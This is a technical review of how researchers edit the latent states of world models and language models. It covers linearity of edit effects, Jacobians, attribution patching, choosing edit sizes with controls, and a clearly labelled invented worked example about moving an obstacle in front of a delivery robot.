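An edit can help later predictions only if something carries its effect forward. To find out what, Yao and colleagues let an edited run continue for one step, reset one part of the state to its value in the unedited run, and measured the gain that remained over steps 9 to 24.

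| Model, task and edit | Nothing reset | Newest frame or code reset | Memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND Crafter, reference patch | 5.43 | 0.01 | 5.40 |
| DreamerV3 Cartpole, Delayed LoReFT | 4.95 | 4.77 | 0.28 |
| STORM Cartpole, reference patch | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

DIAMOND predicts each frame from a short list of recent frames and actions, then adds the new frame to the list (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024, *Diffusion for World Modeling*). It has no recurrent memory, so "memory" in the table means the three frames before the newest one. The newest frame accounted for almost all of the effect, though the comparison slightly favours that result because two of the three earlier frames came before the edit and were the same in both runs.

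In DreamerV3, the edit changed the code, and the next step wrote that change into the recurrent memory. After that, resetting the memory removed almost all of the gain, while resetting the code made little difference. In STORM, the effect depended partly on the newest code and partly on the transformer's stored history.

Resetting one part produces a mixed state, which could itself do damage. For the DreamerV3 and STORM examples in the table, Yao and colleagues repeated the resets after random edits of the same length. In DreamerV3, the loss from resetting the memory was 4.62 points larger after the real edit than after the random one. In STORM, the extra loss was 3.55 points for the code and 2.84 for the history. Mixing states therefore doesn't explain these losses.

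The gain from a successful correction can shrink over time. In one CoinRun level, the reference patch raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the unedited run. The patch's gain shrank over time in five of the nine combinations. On DIAMOND Cartpole, it grew from 6.0 points one step after the edit to 12.7 points at the eighth step.

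Training an editor on later frames, as Delayed LoReFT does, produced more lasting gains in some cases. Delayed LoReFT beat the first version of LoReFT on immediate gain in three of the nine combinations, on sustained gain in five, and on gain over steps 17 to 24 in six. The largest improvement was on DIAMOND Cartpole, where the sustained gain rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points. On DIAMOND CoinRun, however, Delayed LoReFT made the edited frame 8.67 points worse.

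### Repairing a prediction and explaining a choice

Many of the fitted gains are too small to distinguish from zero, and the confidence intervals don't account for variation from retraining each editor. The matched patch is also missing for three of the ten editors, including the manifold editor.

The reference patch is not an upper limit either. On DreamerV3 Cartpole, LoReFT beat it by 2.30 points (confidence interval 1.90 to 2.68). Yao and colleagues did not identify the reason, but LoReFT learns directly from image errors, so it may correct mistakes that the model makes even with the real observation.

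One of their checks suggests that LoReFT's gains are weak evidence of what the model represents. When they set the target to the unchanged predicted image, LoReFT's sustained gains on DreamerV3 Cartpole were still 3.22 and 3.46 points, the same as with the real target. LoReFT seems to have applied much the same repair whatever the target image was. The probe-based editor on STORM Crafter did depend on the target, and its gain fell from 2.06 points with the real target to 0.31 with the unchanged image.

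A repair also has a different aim from an edit meant to explain a choice. In the study, a repair counts as better when it brings the prediction closer to what really happened. Removing the pedestrian from the latent state in the braking-car example should move the prediction further away, so the reference for that edit would have to come from a matched scene without the pedestrian. A researcher would also have to let the agent choose its own actions, whereas Yao and colleagues kept the actions fixed in every run.

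## How large can an edit be before its effect on a rollout stops being linear?

Yao and colleagues' formula for the gain from a small edit multiplies the edit's length by a number set by its direction, so doubling the edit doubles the predicted effect. A researcher could test a tiny edit, which is unlikely to damage the state, and scale up the result to predict the effect of a large one only if the effect stayed linear up to that size. In a small world model of two colliding discs, linear predictions rank the effects of short edits almost perfectly, but they miss much of the effect of an edit about as large as a natural difference.

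### Carrying a small edit through time

The tool for predicting a small edit's effect is the Jacobian, a table of sensitivities. If a world model updates a latent state of 192 numbers, the Jacobian J of one step has 192 rows and 192 columns. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the next state changes as one number in the current state changes. Multiplying J by a small edit δ gives the resulting change in the next state. Sensitivities depend on the state, so each step has its own Jacobian, and a researcher follows the edit for k steps by multiplying by each one in turn:

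δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁ J₀ δ

A disc gliding without friction makes a simple example. With a time step of 0.25, its new position is the old position plus 0.25 times the velocity, and its velocity stays the same. The Jacobian is

| | Old position | Old velocity |
|---|---|---|
| New position | 1 | 0.25 |
| New velocity | 0 | 1 |

An edit that adds 0.1 to the velocity adds 0.025 to the position after one step and 0.3 after 12. It changes only the velocity at first and mostly the position by the end, so an edit's direction can change even when everything is linear. This Jacobian is the same in every state, so the prediction is exact for edits of any size.

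In a neural network, the sensitivities change as the edit moves the state. For a single output, the effect is

effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where g is the gradient, which lists the sensitivities of that output, and H describes how the gradient changes with the state. Doubling a short edit doubles the first term and quadruples the second, so the relative error of the linear prediction roughly doubles. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) applies the same rule to steering and recommends keeping edits short. The rule implies no sharp limit: how long an edit can be depends on how much error the researcher will accept.

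The limit on edit size also depends on the length of the rollout. If an edit grows by a factor of 1.3 at every step, it is 23 times larger after 12 steps and may no longer be within the linear range. *Scaling properties of growing noninfinitesimal perturbations in space-time chaos* describes this in chaotic systems, where a finite error follows the linear equations for a time and then departs from them. For world models, *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (2025) derives a bound on how far a rollout drifts after an error in its latent state. The bound depends on the size of the error, the size of the Jacobians and the number of steps. Disturbances can also shrink, as some repairs to larger world models did.

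*Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) scaled one disturbance up and down and compared the Jacobian's prediction with the difference between two real runs of the forecasting network. The two agreed reasonably well for small disturbances.

### Linear predictions in language models

Language models provide far more evidence on how large an edit can be. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activation with its value on a different input and measure the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every component, so they often use attribution patching instead, which makes a linear estimate of all the effects from a single gradient calculation. When the second input is ordinary text, the edit is a difference between activations that occurs naturally, and the error of the estimate shows how non-linear the response is to edits of that size.

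Early results were poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large. When the patch was applied gradually to one connection in the network, the effect rose quickly and then flattened, so the slope at the start overstated the full effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the combination. They then added the second term of the formula above, either once for the whole edit or separately for each of five equal steps that make up the edit. The table shows four of the combinations.

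| Model and task | Linear estimate | With second term | With second term, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, completing a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia, the edits were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error, while five smaller corrections reduced it. On the fact task, most of the error remained even with five corrections. The edits in that task came from replacing a word with a random one, so they were probably less natural than edits that came from swapping a name.

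Zhang and Wang also found that most of the non-linearity arises in the layers after the edit. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the edited component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). In a rollout, an edit passes through more computation with every step, so non-linearity can build up further.

Linear estimates can get even the sign of an effect wrong. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested them on π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The estimates did not correlate significantly with the true effects across layers (correlation 0.09). For one type of changed instruction, the estimated effect was the largest positive one, but the true effect was negative.

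The errors follow patterns, so they can be partly corrected. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts for the same task. They measured some effects exactly and used the errors they found to correct the remaining estimates, which cut the error in average effects on a fact task by 75% to 79%.

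### Changing a disc's velocity with one edit

In a world model, an edit has to change the next output and keep its effect through a rollout. Liu and Chen tested this by changing a disc's velocity in their two-disc model, which receives positions and velocities as slightly noisy numbers. The model gets the first five frames and the eighth, then receives one edit and runs for 12 steps without further input. Each edit was meant to raise or lower one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. Velocities in this world have a standard deviation of about 0.3.

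They built the edit, or patch, as follows:

1. For 1,024 training cases, they recorded the natural difference between the latent state after the real eighth frame and after the same frame with one velocity changed.
2. They found the four directions that together accounted for the most of these differences.
3. They fitted a regression that takes the discs' current state and the requested change, and predicts how far to move along each direction.

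Four directions were the fewest that worked in at least two of three development models. Liu and Chen then froze the procedure and trained three new models. A test case passed if five errors all stayed within preset limits: those in the edited velocity, quantities that depend on it, the coordinates that should stay the same, the next 12 steps, and consistency with the laws of motion. A model passed if at least 80% of its 256 cases passed in each of two groups.

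| New model | No collision | Collision in the unedited run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% | Pass |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% | Pass |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% | Fail |

The limit on rollout error was 0.55 in the collision group and 0.29 in the other, so the higher rates in the collision column don't mean that collisions were easier to predict.

Random edits of the same length as the learned patch did not pass in any of the three models, so the patch's success depends on its direction. But this control was scored per model, so individual random edits may have passed.

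Liu and Chen used the same control when they edited position instead, requesting shifts of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in three development models. At every size, the intended patch passed the rollout test in all three models, but so did a random edit of the same length and no edit at all. None of the models met the requirement that an edit aimed at the right disc should do better than one aimed at the wrong disc. The shifts were probably too small for the test. If a disc is 0.20 out of place for the whole rollout and everything else is correct, the rollout error is only about 0.10 to 0.13, well within either limit. The result therefore doesn't show that position edits are impossible in this model.

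Linear effects are also additive, which Liu and Chen tested by changing both velocity components of one disc at once. If the latent state responded linearly, the natural difference for the double change would equal the sum of the differences for the two single changes. The gap between that sum and the actual difference was typically 0.62 of their average length, the same as for two equally long vectors 36 degrees apart. In models trained on double changes, it was 0.50. Liu and Chen measured these gaps after rescaling the state so that ordinary variation was equal in all directions, which can magnify differences where the state normally varies little.

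The patch still worked on double changes, with a median of 90% of test cases passing, even though the directions and regression were fitted only to single changes. An edit can therefore work even where latent differences are not fully additive.

### Following the edit through the rollout

In a follow-up with the same kind of model, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, tracked the patch after it entered the state. After one step, the original four directions held only 0.8% to 13.7% of the patch's squared length, depending on the trained model. Four random directions out of 192 would hold about 2%.

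The edit had moved into different directions, much as the gliding disc's change in velocity became a change in position. Chen and Liu multiplied the original four directions by the Jacobians of the unedited run to get four new directions at each step. These held 86.9% to 97.4% of the edit's squared length after one step and 87.8% to 98.3% after 12. A researcher who measured only the original directions would wrongly conclude that the edit had almost vanished.

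To check that the predicted part of the edit affects the future, they replaced the real edited state at a later step with the unedited state plus the change that the Jacobians predicted, then let the model continue. They scored the result on a scale where 0 matches the unedited run and 1 matches the improvement from the original patch. Across nine models and both groups of cases, the 18 medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.03, and 17 were above 0.85. They left out a tenth model because it had failed a check on its ordinary predictions.

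An LSTM, a different kind of recurrent network, gave similar medians of 0.89 to 0.99. It needed six directions instead of four. Its starting edit was easier to get right because Chen and Liu took it from the model's response to the changed velocity.

These restarts are a lenient test of linearity, because the Jacobians are used only to propagate the edit to the restart point. The real, non-linear model computes everything after that.

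### From a tenth of the edit to all of it

In a stricter test, Chen and Liu used a single Jacobian for the whole rollout. This Jacobian predicts how an edit changes the positions and velocities of both discs over the next eight steps, 64 numbers in all.

They first tested 52 directions with probes a tenth as long as the patch. They added and subtracted each probe at two starting points, the patched state and the state that the model reaches by itself when it observes the changed velocity. The median rank correlation between the predicted and actual effect sizes was above 0.999 in every combination of model, group and starting point.

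That figure overstates how linear the model is. A rank correlation only measures whether the predicted effects are in the right order, not whether their sizes are correct. Chen and Liu also picked some directions because their predicted effect was especially large and others because it was zero, and these are easy to rank. They then averaged the effects of adding and subtracting each probe, which cancels much of the second-order term.

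For the full patch, they started from the unedited state and measured

error = ‖actual change − predicted change‖ / ‖actual change‖

An error of 1 is as bad as predicting that the edit does nothing. The table gives medians over 64 cases for each of three models. It also includes the results of a second test, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Model | Error, no collision | Error, collision | Midpoint deviation, no collision | Midpoint deviation, collision |
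|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 1.16 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Even in the best case, the linear prediction is off by about a fifth of the true change (0.19), and in model A with collisions it is worse than predicting no change. The patch approximates a natural difference, so an edit of roughly natural size is already outside the linear range of these models. If the second-order term were the only source of error, scaling the patch to a tenth of its size would reduce the 0.19 to about 0.02. Chen and Liu give the error only for the full patch, so it is unclear how quickly the prediction gets worse as the edit grows.

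They did examine the path between the two ends. Let γ be the dose, from 0 for the unedited state to 1 for the full patch:

z_γ = z + γ Δz

At each dose, the rollout has a Jacobian R_γ, which gives the effect of adding slightly more of the patch. Summing these small effects over the whole path gives the total:

total effect = ∫₀¹ R_γ Δz dγ

Chen and Liu computed the sum from 33 evenly spaced doses, and it typically matched the real effect to within a few millionths. The equation holds by calculus, so the match mainly confirms that their calculations are sound. But a sum over so few points would be very unlikely to be this accurate if the response jumped suddenly between them. The response therefore seems to bend smoothly along this path, whereas Janiak and colleagues found plateaus and jumps in language models.

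The midpoint test checks whether the Jacobian changes at a steady rate along the path. The deviation is the gap between the Jacobian at half dose and the average of the Jacobians at the two ends, divided by the difference between the ends. Suppose the state were a single number, with a sensitivity of 1 at zero dose and 3 at full dose. If the sensitivity at half dose is 2, the deviation is 0 and the total effect is 2. The average of the two ends predicts this exactly, while the starting sensitivity alone predicts 1. If the sensitivity at half dose is 2.6, the deviation is 0.3 and the total effect is about 2.4, but the average of the two ends still predicts 2.

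Chen and Liu had decided in advance to count a model as clearly non-linear if both measures exceeded 0.10 in both groups. Models A and B met this criterion, but Model C did not, because its midpoint deviation was 0.08 in the group without collisions. Model C's response in that group is still non-linear, but its slope changes at a nearly steady rate, so Jacobians from both ends of the path would probably predict the effect well.

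### A correct response can be non-linear

In all three models, the linear prediction was worse for the collision group. A good model should behave this way, because collisions are non-linear. Suppose a disc moves at a speed of 0.25 toward a second, stationary disc, with a gap of 0.9 between their edges. In 12 steps it covers 0.75, so it doesn't reach the second disc. If an edit raises its speed enough, it hits the second disc head-on, transfers all its speed to it, and stops.

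| Speed added | Distance the second disc moves |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.066 | 0.05 |
| 0.132 | 0.25 |
| 0.264 | 0.64 |

Doubling the smallest edit makes the second disc move five times as far. A tiny edit would not move it at all, so a Jacobian computed at the unedited state predicts no movement for an edit of any size. A model with a linear response would get this scene wrong, so the model should be judged by whether its response to each edit matches the simulator's response to the same change in speed.

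The larger errors in the collision group aren't proof that changed collisions caused those errors. Chen and Liu describe the group as cases where the edit changes later contact between the discs, but the definition in their first study requires only that the unedited run contains a contact and that the edit shifts some later coordinate by at least 0.0001.

In the group without collisions, motion is free, so the real effect of a velocity change is exactly linear, as it was for the gliding disc. The linear prediction still missed by 0.19 to 0.42, so the non-linearity must come from the network. The network may store velocity along a curve and read it out correctly, in which case a straight path through the latent space would change the velocity unevenly without the network being at fault. Alternatively, the states partway along the path could be off-manifold, like the midpoint of a straight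 line between two weekdays. Chen and Liu caution that half the patch is not the same as half the velocity change. Comparing the half-dose state with the state the model reaches after observing half the velocity change would help separate these explanations.

A linear response doesn't show that an edit is meaningful. Most of the 52 probes pointed in random directions, and the Jacobian still predicted the order of their effects.

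### Would larger world models behave the same way?

The full-dose results come from three trained copies of one small network with about 500,000 weights, in a world with two discs and no actions. The model receives positions and velocities directly instead of inferring them from images. It has no normalisation layers or random sampling, either of which could change the edit size at which linearity fails.

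Sampling matters most for models such as Dreamer, where an edit to the logits either switches the sampled class or has no effect. With fixed random draws, the linear prediction of the edit's effect on a single run is zero, which is correct until the edit is large enough to switch a class and badly wrong after that.

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) trained DreamerV3 on video of a pendulum, recovered a constraint that the model's latent states approximately obey, and edited the state to satisfy it more closely. This edit reduced rollout error at a range of strengths, while using a matched random constraint usually increased it. The direction of the edit therefore mattered, but the experiment doesn't test linearity, because rollout error need not change in proportion to an edit even when the predicted frames do.

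## How should the size of a world-model edit be chosen?

Researchers usually edit a world model to learn whether its latent state represents something, such as an obstacle's position, and whether the model uses that information. An edit of a suitable size makes the model respond as it would if the obstacle had really moved, while edits of the same size in other directions do not. Finding this size requires a reference length from the model's own states, a range of edit sizes and several controls.

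### What must the response show?

A rollout's frames can look normal even if the model ignored the edit or the edit changed the wrong thing, so a coherent rollout is not enough to show that the edit worked. Shih and colleagues distinguish three claims that an edit might support and give a test for each. The last column of the table adds an equivalent for a model of a robot and an obstacle.

| Claim | Test | World-model equivalent |
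|---|---|---|
| The edit changes the output directly | Edit just before the output | The obstacle moves in one decoded frame |
| Later computation responds to the edit | Edit earlier and check the behaviour | The rollout or the planned route changes |
| The model uses the edited value as a state | Write a new value, vary the next operation and check each result | Each possible action leads to the outcome that fits the new position |

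Their puzzle experiment met the last standard because the model's answers changed with both the flipped bit and the next move. They also pasted in activations from runs in which the puzzle had continued with a different value from the one the current move required. In the two versions of the puzzle, the model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases and copied the other run's value in the rest.

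A probe could read the bit perfectly in the original model, a version trained only on final answers, and a version trained to write down every state. Only the version trained to write down every state used the edited bit, while the other two stayed at chance.

Very different edits can also produce similar outputs. In one version of the puzzle, editing the bit produced the intended next state in 80% of cases, and adding a steering vector did so in 64%. But the steering vector was 2.2 times as long as the edit to the bit, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that Shih and colleagues had identified as holding the bit.

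An edit of natural size may have no effect because it is in the wrong place. The two oversized steering vectors from the same study had almost no effect at natural length, and neither did replacing the whole activation at that layer with the one from the correct prompt. The information may be at other layers or positions, or spread across several. Researchers can test for this by copying in a real state, as Yao and colleagues did with their reference patches, before blaming the edit's length or direction.

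An edit of natural size can produce the right answer through a mechanism the network never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a network with three hidden units that sorts states into classes A and B. Adding the mean difference between the classes turns one class-B state into an A, but only by activating the third unit, which is inactive for every ordinary state of either class. The edit has length 0.87, which is less than the distance between ordinary A and B states, which are at least 1 apart. The same edit also turns the other class-B state into an A, but through a unit that class A normally uses.

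### Check the model before editing it

An edit imitates a change in the world, so the researcher first needs to know how the model responds to the real change. If the model predicts the wrong outcome when its input shows an obstacle in a new place, a perfect edit of the obstacle's position will produce the same wrong prediction.

Vakalis developed a check of this kind for the effects of actions:

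1. A readout trained on encoded real frames must recover the quantity of interest from new frames.
2. After an action in the simulator, the same readout must detect the action's effect in the real later frames.
3. If both checks succeed, the readout measures the effect that the model predicts by itself, for comparison with the real one.

The table gives R² for each stage. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative R² for an effect means the prediction is worse than predicting no effect. LeWorldModel and PreJEPA are world models that predict features of future images. Cheetah is the simulated running robot, and in Finger Spin a robotic finger spins a hinged object.

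| Model and task | Current value | Effect in real frames | Effect predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Cheetah (3 copies) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 |
| PreJEPA, Cheetah (5 copies) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| LeWorldModel, Finger Spin (3 copies) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

In all eleven cases, the model's prediction was less accurate than a readout from the real later frame. Only one of the three Finger Spin copies did worse than predicting no effect, so one copy passing does not guarantee that another will.

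Low training error can't replace this check. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2, the error in predicted reward was small and nearly constant, but the error in task variables such as speed varied widely. The agent's performance fell as the error in task variables grew (rank correlation −0.90).

Vakalis compared actions and did not edit latent states. To adapt the check for an obstacle's position, a researcher could show the model two scenes that differ only in where the obstacle is, run both rollouts with the same actions, and compare the difference between them with the difference in the simulator. If the model gets the difference wrong, an edit can still test how the model represents position. The edit should then be compared with the model's own response to the observed change, because even a perfect edit would look like a failure when compared with the simulator's response.

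### Measure the natural difference

The researcher measures the distance between the two latent states in each of the same pairs of scenes and uses the median as the unit of length. The spread matters too, because an edit of one fixed length may be too long for some scenes and too short for others.

In a recurrent model, the distance also depends on how long the model has seen the change. If a GRU's gate stays at 0.2 and the new content stays constant, the memory moves 20% of the way to its new value after one frame, 67% after five and 89% after ten. An obstacle that jumps in the last frame therefore gives a shorter reference distance than one that has been in the new place all along. The model may also represent the jump itself, so pairs that differ from the first frame onward are the better reference for a claim about where the obstacle is.

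Two encodings of the same scene can also differ if the model samples its states at random. If moving the obstacle changes the state little more than a fresh random draw does, the researcher needs more samples or a different place to edit. For a discrete code like Dreamer's, the size of the natural difference depends on how many variables changed. Codes that differ in k variables are √(2k) apart, so a distance of 2.8 means four variables have changed class.

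### Test a ladder of doses

Doses of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times the natural difference cover the useful range. The small doses show whether the response begins smoothly or only after a plateau, although even a linear response to them may not predict the effect of a full dose. The doses above 1 show how much larger the edit can get before almost any edit of the same length would change the behaviour.

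A researcher can make an edit smaller by adding half of the vector for a two-metre move or all of the vector for a one-metre move. If positions lie along a curve in latent space, only the second is likely to produce an ordinary state. For a continuous variable, both are worth testing. If half of the long vector causes damage but the full short vector does not, the damage comes from the straight path and not from the model's representation of the midpoint.

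These doses assume a single edit at one layer and one time step. If the researcher repeats the edit, as Hong and colleagues did in their robot models, the relevant length is the total displacement that has built up in the state.

### Compare the edit with other edits

At least three control conditions should be run with the same scenes, actions and random draws. One is a run without an edit, which shows how often the result would pass anyway, as happened with small position edits in the two-disc model.

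Random edits of the same length show when length alone starts to change the behaviour. Each scene needs several random directions, because many directions have little effect on the output. But random directions can still be too weak a comparison. In the Qwen model that Shih and colleagues steered, the intended vector produced 54% of the reference gain and a random vector 18%, but a vector for a different task, scaled to the same length, produced 67%. Beating the random vector was therefore weak evidence for the intended direction. In Llama, the intended vector produced 82%, and none of the other directions produced more than 9%.

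A wrong-target edit provides this stricter comparison in a world model. For example, it could move a box that stands away from both routes, using the same method and edit length as the obstacle edit. If the planner reacts equally to both edits, its reaction is not specific to the obstacle.

### Track more than the intended change

At each edit size, the researcher should measure whether the obstacle moved in the predicted frames and whether anything else, such as the robot or the walls, moved with it. They should use a readout that was not used to construct the edit, to avoid the circularity of the VideoMAE experiment. They should also measure the edited frame and the later rollout separately, as Yao and colleagues did.

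A researcher can also measure how far the edited state is from ordinary ones. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ of ordinary states is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where Σ is their covariance. It measures distance relative to how much ordinary states vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated, moving 5 units from the mean gives a distance of 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

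The nearest-neighbour distance is the length of the gap between x and the closest of a stored set of ordinary states:

d(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance can disagree. If ordinary states form a circular ring, their mean is the empty centre, so the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, while every state on the ring has a distance of 1.4. The nearest-neighbour distance correctly marks the centre as unusual, but it weights all directions equally and needs many stored states. Either distance needs a threshold set with ordinary states that were not used to define that distance. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* likewise sets its scale with activations held out from the evaluation.

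*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance limit to set the steering strength, α, directly in language models. The method first reduces the activations to their main directions of variation, because distances and covariances are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. It then uses the largest α that keeps the edited activation within the 95th percentile of Mahalanobis distances for the desired behaviour. If no α does so, it uses the one that comes closest. In all six models tested, this gave a better average steering score than plain addition at fixed strengths of 1 and 1.5.

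For interpretation, such a limit is better used as a maximum than as a target, since a smaller edit may already produce the full response. If the distance is measured after reducing the dimensions, an edit can leave the ordinary region along a discarded direction without changing that distance, so the length of the discarded part needs a separate check.

An edit can stay close to ordinary states and still work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every unedited test prompt but were activated by some edits, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. On a task with gendered pronouns, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying those edits, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse than chance because the edits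 that depended on the hidden pathways tended to be closer to ordinary states than the other successful edits. Mahalanobis distance scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

A test of the later layers worked better. It kept each neuron there within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed neurons outside their usual range. When the pathway used unusual combinations of ordinary values, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Because Liu and Chen built the pathways themselves, these results don't show how common such pathways are. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range.

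Distance is also a limited guide to prediction errors in world models. Vakalis found that distance from the training data had a rank correlation with error of 0.52 in TD-MPC2 and 0.14 in LeWorldModel. Disagreement among several predictions correlated more strongly with error, at 0.78 and 0.42 respectively. The errors came from unusual situations and actions rather than latent edits, but the results are still a reason to record disagreement as well as distance where the model provides it.

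Finally, the edit should be tested in several contexts. Grant and colleagues show that an edit can bring a hidden pathway close to its threshold, so that it looks harmless in one context but changes the output in another. For example, an edited planner might react normally in an empty corridor but fail when a second robot appears.

### Choose the dose on separate data

A researcher who tries seven doses and reports the best one on the same scenes is more likely to report a chance success than one who tries a single dose. If each dose had an independent 5% chance of passing by accident, at least one would pass about 30% of the time. Results at different doses are related, so the true figure would be lower, but the bias remains. Researchers should therefore use calibration scenes to choose the layer, direction, dose and passing rule, and report the result on new scenes.

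The report should still give the results at every dose on the new scenes, with the controls beside them, so that readers can see whether the chosen dose lies in a broad usable range or a narrow one. It should also give the edit's length, the length of the unedited state and the natural difference, so that other researchers can convert the doses to their own scale.

Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, often in language models:

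| Step | Where researchers have used it | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Check the model first | Vakalis, for actions in world models | The same check before a latent edit |
| Use the natural difference as the unit | Shih and colleagues in language models; Hong and colleagues in robot models | Whether one dose range suits different world models |
| Add random edits of equal length | Bush and colleagues; Yao and colleagues | The full dose ladder with these controls |
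| Add a wrong-target edit | The experiments on two colliding discs | Image-based world models |
| Limit the distance from ordinary states | Vogels and colleagues, in language models | World-model rollouts |
| Choose the dose on separate data | Raj; Shih and colleagues; Yao and colleagues | Nothing specific to this step |

The combination, the range from 0.1 to 1.5, and the passing rule in the next example are proposals. No study has tested the combination as a whole.

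### A worked example: moving an obstacle

The numbers in this example are invented. A delivery robot can take a left or a right aisle. An obstacle stands one metre right of centre and blocks the right aisle, so the planner sends the robot left. A researcher edits the latent state to place the obstacle one metre left of centre, which should send the robot right.

The model passes the first check because the planner changes route in 96% of scenes when the model is given real frames with the obstacle on the left. The median distance between matching latent states is 8, and a typical state has length 40, so a dose of 1 has a relative strength of 0.2.

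Before testing, the researcher decides to use the smallest dose that meets three conditions:

- The route changes at least 90% as often as it does after the real change, which means in at least 86.4% of scenes.
- Neither control changes the route more than 5 percentage points more often than no edit does.
- At most 10% of edited states lie beyond the 95th percentile of distances for ordinary states.

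The rule selects a dose of 1 on 100 calibration scenes. The table gives results for 200 new scenes. The first row uses a fresh set of random draws with no edit.

| Dose | Obstacle in predicted frames | Route changes, obstacle edit | Route changes, random edit | Route changes, wrong object | Unusual states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m right | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.97 m right | 2% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
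| 0.25 | 0.80 m right | 3% | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 m right | 24% | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 0.55 m left | 81% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.98 m left | 94% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| 1.25 | 1.15 m left | 95% | 17% | 13% | 31% |
| 1.5 | no clear position | 88% | 46% | 39% | 72% |

At a dose of 1, the edit changes the route almost as often as the real change does, while the controls barely differ from no edit. A researcher who tested only a dose of 1.5 would also see a high success rate, but random edits of that length change the route in nearly half of the scenes.

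The low rate at 0.5 is consistent with a successful edit, because in most scenes the model still places the obstacle to the right of centre, so the route should stay the same. The share of unusual states is slightly higher at 0.5 than at 1, as one would expect if the straight path briefly leaves a curve.

The route changes because the predicted collisions change. Without an edit, the model predicts a collision on the right route in 93% of scenes and on the left in 3%. At a dose of 1, it predicts one on the right in 5% and on the left in 91%. After a random edit at a dose of 1.5, both are near 50%, so the planner is choosing almost at random.

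The researcher also tests whether the edited position serves as a state, using 50 more scenes in which a closed gate blocks the right aisle. The edit should now make the robot stop, and it does in 45 of them. An edit that only pushed the planner toward "go right" would have sent the robot into the gate.

### Can early signs predict the outcome?

Testing a full ladder of edit sizes with controls requires many rollouts. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reduced a similar computational burden for language models in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* by predicting the outcome from the first few tokens. They generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A language-model judge labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered.

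For each answer, they compared the activations with and without steering on the same opening tokens, at several layers. A classifier made of many small decision trees then used these comparisons to predict which of the three outcomes the answer was labelled with. For difference-of-means vectors, it scored about 0.8 on concepts from its training data and about 0.7 on new ones, on a measure that weights the three outcomes equally and has a maximum of 1.

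Over-steering was the easiest outcome to predict, and the classifier recognised 87% to 93% of over-steered answers. It mistook 20% to 37% of the successful answers for under-steered ones. The direction of the change in activations was more useful to the classifier than its length, and the first two tokens provided more than three-quarters of the predictive information.

Fan and colleagues used these predictions to decide which strengths to try first for each prompt. Their search found a successful strength about 98% as often as trying every strength did, and it generated about 11% as many tokens.

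No one has tested this method on world models. The analogous approach would use the first one or two predicted steps to rule out doses that are clearly too strong. Using those steps to choose the best dose would be riskier, because an edit can improve the current frame and still make later ones worse. The method also can't replace the controls, because the classifier predicts whether an edit will work but doesn't explain why.

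### Can natural-sized edits test beliefs the agent never held?

If an agent has never believed that an obstacle was in a certain place, there may be no natural difference to measure. Limiting edits to natural sizes would then seem to rule out some of the most interesting questions, such as how the agent would act on a belief that contradicts what it sees.

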